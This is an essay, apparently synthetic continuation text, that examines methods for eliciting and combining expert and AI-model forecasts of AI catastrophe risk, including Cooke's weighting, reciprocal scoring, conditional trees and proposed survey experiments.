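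These procedures help with some problems. Someone who reads "by 2100" as "in the year 2100" will probably notice the mistake when they see other people's reasons. But extra rounds can't correct a habit that everyone shares, and they can make a group look better informed than it is. Suppose five experts put the risk by 2100 at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%. They see the median of 2%, and each moves halfway towards it. The median stays at 2%, but the mean falls from 8.7% to 5.4% and the answers move much closer together, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

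The best evidence for IDEA also comes from questions that researchers could check fairly soon. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA has helped experts predict which research findings will replicate. The XPT followed much the same steps for AI catastrophe, and hardly anyone changed their mind. More rounds would probably not have changed the risk curve much.

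### Weighting experts by their answers to other questions

Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions called seed questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions or will soon learn them. For each one, an expert gives three values that the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

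With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers in the four ranges. Here are two imaginary experts:

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Erik | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Fay | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through bad luck, do at least as badly as the one being scored. Half of the true answers fell outside Fay's outer values, when only a tenth should have, so her score is tiny. The organisers multiply this score by an informativeness score, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* calls even a twofold difference in informativeness very noticeable, so Fay's informativeness can't make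 up for a calibration score thousands of times lower than Erik's. The final answer is a weighted average in which her estimates have almost no weight.

There is some evidence that such weights work. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that, across 45 studies, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 and beat both equal weights and the single best expert in 27. But the comparison used the method's own score, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. A later analysis of 62 studies was fairer because it set the weights on some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* cites it in defence of using Cooke's model to forecast how much ice sheets will contribute to sea-level rise. Even that analysis only shows that the weights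 carry over to other seed questions whose answers the researchers could look up.

Whether short-range seed questions can justify weights on experts' long-range answers depends on what the two sets of questions have in common. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* says they should be closely related. For example, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* used past changes in food prices to weight experts' forecasts of future ones. For AI, the obvious seed questions are about next year's benchmark scores, company revenues and computing costs. Experts' answers would show who understands the pace of AI progress and who is overconfident, but not who is right about how dangerous very capable AI would be.

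Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions can change the combined estimate a hundredfold, depending on whether the weights apply to the whole forecast or only to the timeline. Suppose Erik gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Fay gives a 30% chance of arrival and a 20% risk. Their overall estimates are 0.06% and 6%. If Erik gets all the weight because of his seed answers, the combined estimate is 0.06%. If he gets all the weight for the timeline but the two risk estimates are averaged, it is 60% × 10%, or about 6%. The seed questions justify, at most, weighting the timelines. The XPT found no link between short-range accuracy and views about long-range risk, which is another reason not to apply the weights to the risk estimates.

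AI seed questions may also contain less evidence than they seem to, because a single advance in language models can raise many benchmark scores at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes adjusting for this with an "effective number" of seed questions. Under a common formula for equally correlated observations, ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent questions.

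Another limitation of Cooke's model is that experts estimate quantities, while a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Organisers could ask how many people AI will have killed by 2050, but an expert who sees a 2% risk of 800 million deaths would give a 95% value far below that, so none of the expert's three answers would reflect the catastrophe. A 99% value would capture it, but checking whether experts are calibrated at that level would take hundreds of seed questions.

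### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for 2050 and 2100, does without a known answer. Because it rewards forecasters for predicting each other, the organisers can award prizes as soon as everyone has answered. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recommend these steps:

1. Recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
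2. Ask each person to research the question and predict the other team's median forecast.
3. Calculate both medians.
4. Pay each person a prize that falls with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

Suppose the prize is $100 minus $1 times the square of the gap, in percentage points, between a forecaster's answer and the other team's median. If that median is 4% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, someone who answered 5% is one point away and gets $99. Someone who answered 12% is eight points away, so they lose $64 and get $36.

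Karger and colleagues use an example to explain why rewarding forecasters for matching one another could make them look for the truth. Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three settle on any one of these, nobody gains by switching alone, so they might well settle on zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect to reach the same number by doing it too, only 500 million is stable. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues more simply that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

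Staying honest is harder for a forecaster who thinks the others are wrong. In the paper's model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, so their best answer is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. Someone who believes the risk is 12%, expects the others to say 4%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth would do best to answer 6%.

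The main evidence for reciprocal scoring is an experiment from June 2021. Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, share prices and the temperature in New York. They promised one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, the typical error was almost the same in the first two groups and larger in the control group. When they scored each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding accuracy directly.

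Reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as prizes for accuracy when the outcome is less than four weeks away. At that range, forecasters guessing what a panel will say can start from recent figures. For AI risk in 2100, they might start from the best-known published estimates instead.

In a second study, Karger and colleagues gave two separate teams of accurate forecasters two weeks to predict US deaths from COVID-19 under various policies. The teams ranked the policies' effectiveness very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But the forecasters expected far too few deaths. In early August 2020, their median forecast for that year was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A payment rule based on agreement can't penalise an error that both teams make.

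Shared errors are more worrying for AI risk, since nobody will discover them for decades. If long-range questions make everybody's estimates too high, each team in reciprocal scoring will predict high answers from the other and win prizes for it, so the method would preserve the distortion researchers want to detect.

Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy for a different problem, private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so forecasters do better by using it. Unpublished results at an AI company are harder to find. If each person has a 1% chance of knowing about them, the chance that nobody does is 61%, and an insider is often better off ignoring them.

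The rule in the example would also give almost no reward for getting very small probabilities right. If the other team's median is 0.01%, someone who answers 0.35% loses about 12 cents, although their estimate is 35 times as high. Rewarding closeness on a log scale would fix this, but the prize would then depend heavily on whether people write 0.01% or 0.0001%, which is often a fairly arbitrary choice.

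Some participants may respond less to these incentives than the theory assumes. After the COVID-19 study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. In the XPT, the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range risk forecasts (Karger et al., 2025). If they used these estimates to adjust their own answers, they probably adjusted too little. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method would be worth using even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead.

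### Linking 2100 to events that come sooner

A conditional tree connects a distant outcome to events that people can observe much earlier. A forecaster gives the chance of extinction by 2100, the chance of some warning sign by 2030, and the chance of extinction if the warning sign appears. Together, these determine the chance of extinction if it does not appear. Suppose someone puts extinction at 1%, thinks the warning sign is 40% likely, and would double their estimate to 2% if it appeared. That branch contributes 40% × 2%, or 0.8 percentage points, to the 1% total. The other branch is 60% likely and must contribute the remaining 0.2 points, so the forecaster is committed to lowering their estimate to 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33%, if the sign has not appeared by 2030.

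*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, selected a few, and surveyed eight superforecasters skeptical of AI risk and eleven experts concerned about it. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25%, and the experts put it at about 17%.

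The table shows how some of the events would change those estimates. "Uncertainty resolved" is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they should expect to lose by learning whether the event happens. It is low if the event is very unlikely or would hardly change their mind.

| Event | Superforecasters' estimate multiplied by | Uncertainty resolved | Experts' estimate multiplied by | Uncertainty resolved |
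|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting or moving freely | 13 | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| By 2030, specialists think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people unintentionally and the response is ineffective | 23 | 6.3% | – | – |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2.4 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
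| By 2070, no AGI exists that passes tests of alignment | 0.8 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 14.7% |

The thirteenfold increase in the first row comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. The other seven would not have changed their estimates on average. The 2050 event with a million deaths also scores high because of one person's strong opinion.

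Even the best 2030 events resolve only a few percent of the uncertainty. If these people have predicted their own reactions correctly, they will know little more in 2030 about who was right about 2100. The study of skeptics and concerned participants had a similar result. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that the best short-term question would be expected to narrow the 25-percentage-point gap between the two sides by only about one point.

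Several events together can change a forecast more than one event alone. Seven of the superforecasters later considered every combination of four events. By then, their average estimate of extinction had reached 0.94%. It would rise to 6.2% if the pathogens became feasible and AI also killed over a million people. If all four events happened, it would rise to 10.7 times its starting value, or about 10%, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times that value.

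The experts' answers give some support to the idea that expected AI progress drives their long-range estimates. The question that mattered most to them was whether developers can build aligned AGI by 2070, which an estimate for 2030 would barely reflect. The superforecasters gave more weight to visible harm. But only four to six experts answered each question, so McCaslin and colleagues treat the differences between the groups as weak evidence.

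People may also be poor at predicting how they would change their minds. Between July 2023 and early 2024, the superforecasters' average estimate rose almost fourfold because two of them sharply revised their estimates. This rise did not require any of the listed events to happen, yet it was larger than most of the changes they had predicted for major warning signs. Many participants also gave conditional estimates that broke the rules of probability until they were asked during the survey to reconsider.

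Researchers can test conditional forecasts long before 2100 by returning to the same people in 2030, seeing which events occurred, and comparing their new estimates with the ones they said they would give. Researchers could already do this with the biorisk specialists in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They expected the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic to be five times as high if language models reached certain benchmarks, and models reached some of those much sooner than the specialists had forecast.

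### Asking AI models about every horizon

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026, asks four AI models the same questions at horizons from six months to 2100. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The Institute chose the models with the highest scores on an index of AI capabilities, taking one from each model family, and reports the unweighted median of their forecasts. The forecasts below are from 10 September.

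| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| AI figure as a share of the total | 25% | 43% | 71% | 65% |

In the models' forecasts, AI becomes a much larger part of the danger over the next few decades, whereas its share of the LEAP experts' medians stays close to half. When the models assumed faster progress, with AI capabilities in six months at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. Under the arrival-time model, the same assumption should raise the 2100 estimate by a smaller factor.

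Subtracting the AI figures from the totals leaves a rough estimate of the risk from everything else, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics. It is 0.03% for the first 12 months and then about 0.18% a year until the end of 2030. This increase looks more like an artifact. It is hard to see why the non-AI risk should jump sixfold after September 2027, though the next year may well be somewhat safer than later ones because no such disaster is under way. Subtracting medians is imprecise, especially with such small numbers, but the phrase "within 12 months" may prompt the models to give tiny answers. If it has the same effect on their AI estimates, some of the steepness at the start of their AI curve has nothing to do with AI progress.

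The median of 6% for 2050 also hides a disagreement, with answers ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). With four models, the median is the average of the middle two answers, and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both are at least 4.5%. Three models therefore gave between 4.5% and 7.5%, while Opus 5 gave slightly less than the LEAP experts' 2%.

The models' forecasts are worth taking seriously because, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. As with people, though, success on questions that resolve soon is little evidence of accuracy on questions about 2100. The models also learned from human writing, so they have probably picked up any bias that people's long-range estimates share. Agreement between models and experts is therefore weak evidence that their estimates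 are right. Agreement among the four models isn't much stronger evidence, because their training data overlap and they come from only two companies.

Language models may be most useful as subjects for experiments. Researchers can ask a model about 2030 in one session and about 2100 in another, without the model remembering the first. Because models don't get tired, researchers could repeat this with hundreds of dates and wordings in an afternoon. The results would show which changes in a question are worth testing on experts, but not how experts would respond.

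### Experiments that would separate information from artifact

A more decisive test would vary how experts answer while leaving their information about AI the same. The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| More years of exposure | People give the same risk to any two periods of equal length |
| Expected AI progress | The risk per year climbs around the time each person expects very capable AI, however the survey asks |
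| Too little adjustment for the length of the period | Separate groups asked about 2030 and 2100 give similar answers |
| Psychological distance | Near and far periods of equal length get different risks, even for asteroids |
| Vague wording | A list of routes to catastrophe changes the 2100 estimate by a different factor from the 2030 estimate |
| Survey format | The curve changes when people see different dates, or when the survey asks for years instead of probabilities |

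The simplest experiment randomly gives some experts a single date and others all three. A third group could see 2030, 2035 and 2040. If these experts hold the beliefs that the LEAP medians imply, their 2040 answer should be about 1.2%. If they mostly enter three rising numbers that look reasonable, their 2040 answer will be closer to the 5% that LEAP's experts gave for 2100, because each is the last answer on its form.

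Survey organisers could also ask for the risk in separate periods. The LEAP medians imply a risk of 0.3% up to the end of 2030, 1.7% from 2031 to 2050 if nothing has happened before then, and 3.1% from 2051 to 2100 on the same condition. A random half of the panel could estimate the risk for each period directly while the other half gives cumulative estimates. If the separate risks combine to much more than 5%, naming a period probably makes it seem more dangerous, as it did for the doctors in Tel Aviv. If they combine to much less, the cumulative question may be inflating estimates for the later decades.

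Asking about periods would also let researchers test the effect of psychological distance on its own. Experts could estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from 2027 to 2031, and from 2090 to 2094 if none has happened by then. The true risk is practically the same in both periods if the question tells experts to assume that defences won't improve. If an expert gives the later period twice the risk, distance alone has doubled their estimate. Researchers could then check whether the same expert's AI risk estimates more than double between those periods.

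A panel could test question formats by asking half its members for probabilities for fixed years and the other half a two-step question like the one LEAP used for AGI. People with firm beliefs should produce the same curve either way. If the second group puts much more of the risk before 2050, as surveys of AI timelines suggest it would, then neither curve is very reliable on its own. Each half could also be split again, with some people entering percentages and others "1 in X".

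To test the effect of vague wording, the experiment needs four groups, who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 or by 2100, with or without a list of ways it might happen. If the list raised the median from 0.3% to 0.4% for 2030 and from 5% to 10% for 2100, people would have been overlooking more of the distant routes, and the published curves would be too flat by this measure. If the list raised the 2030 estimate but left the 2100 estimate unchanged, people had probably already allowed for routes they couldn't name in their 2100 estimates. A list can also raise estimates by making a catastrophe more vivid, so two further groups should see an equally long list of ways that people might prevent one.

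These experiments could all run within a few weeks. Asking the same people about the same calendar dates every year takes longer, but it is the best way to learn whether estimates depend on the date or on how far away it is. If the yearly risk is constant and there is no relevant news, an expert who gave 0.3% for 2030 in mid-2026 should give about 0.23% in mid-2027 and 0.10% in mid-2029, because less time remains. Their estimate for 2100 should fall only from 5% to about 4.8% over the same three years. An expert who still answers 0.3% for 2030 in mid-2029 is either more worried than before or repeating a fixed impression.

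Yearly surveys can't fully separate the effect of a shrinking horizon from the effect of news. When a person's estimate for 2050 rises between 2027 and 2030, the date is three years closer, but they have also seen three more years of AI progress. Asking about AGI dates in the same survey would help, because people whose timelines haven't changed should have little reason to raise their risk estimates. Repeating the asteroid question would also help, since its answer shouldn't depend on AI progress. If estimates for asteroids and AI drift in the same direction as 2050 approaches, the horizon is probably affecting them. If only the AI estimates move, and they move most among people whose timelines have changed, forecasters are responding to information.
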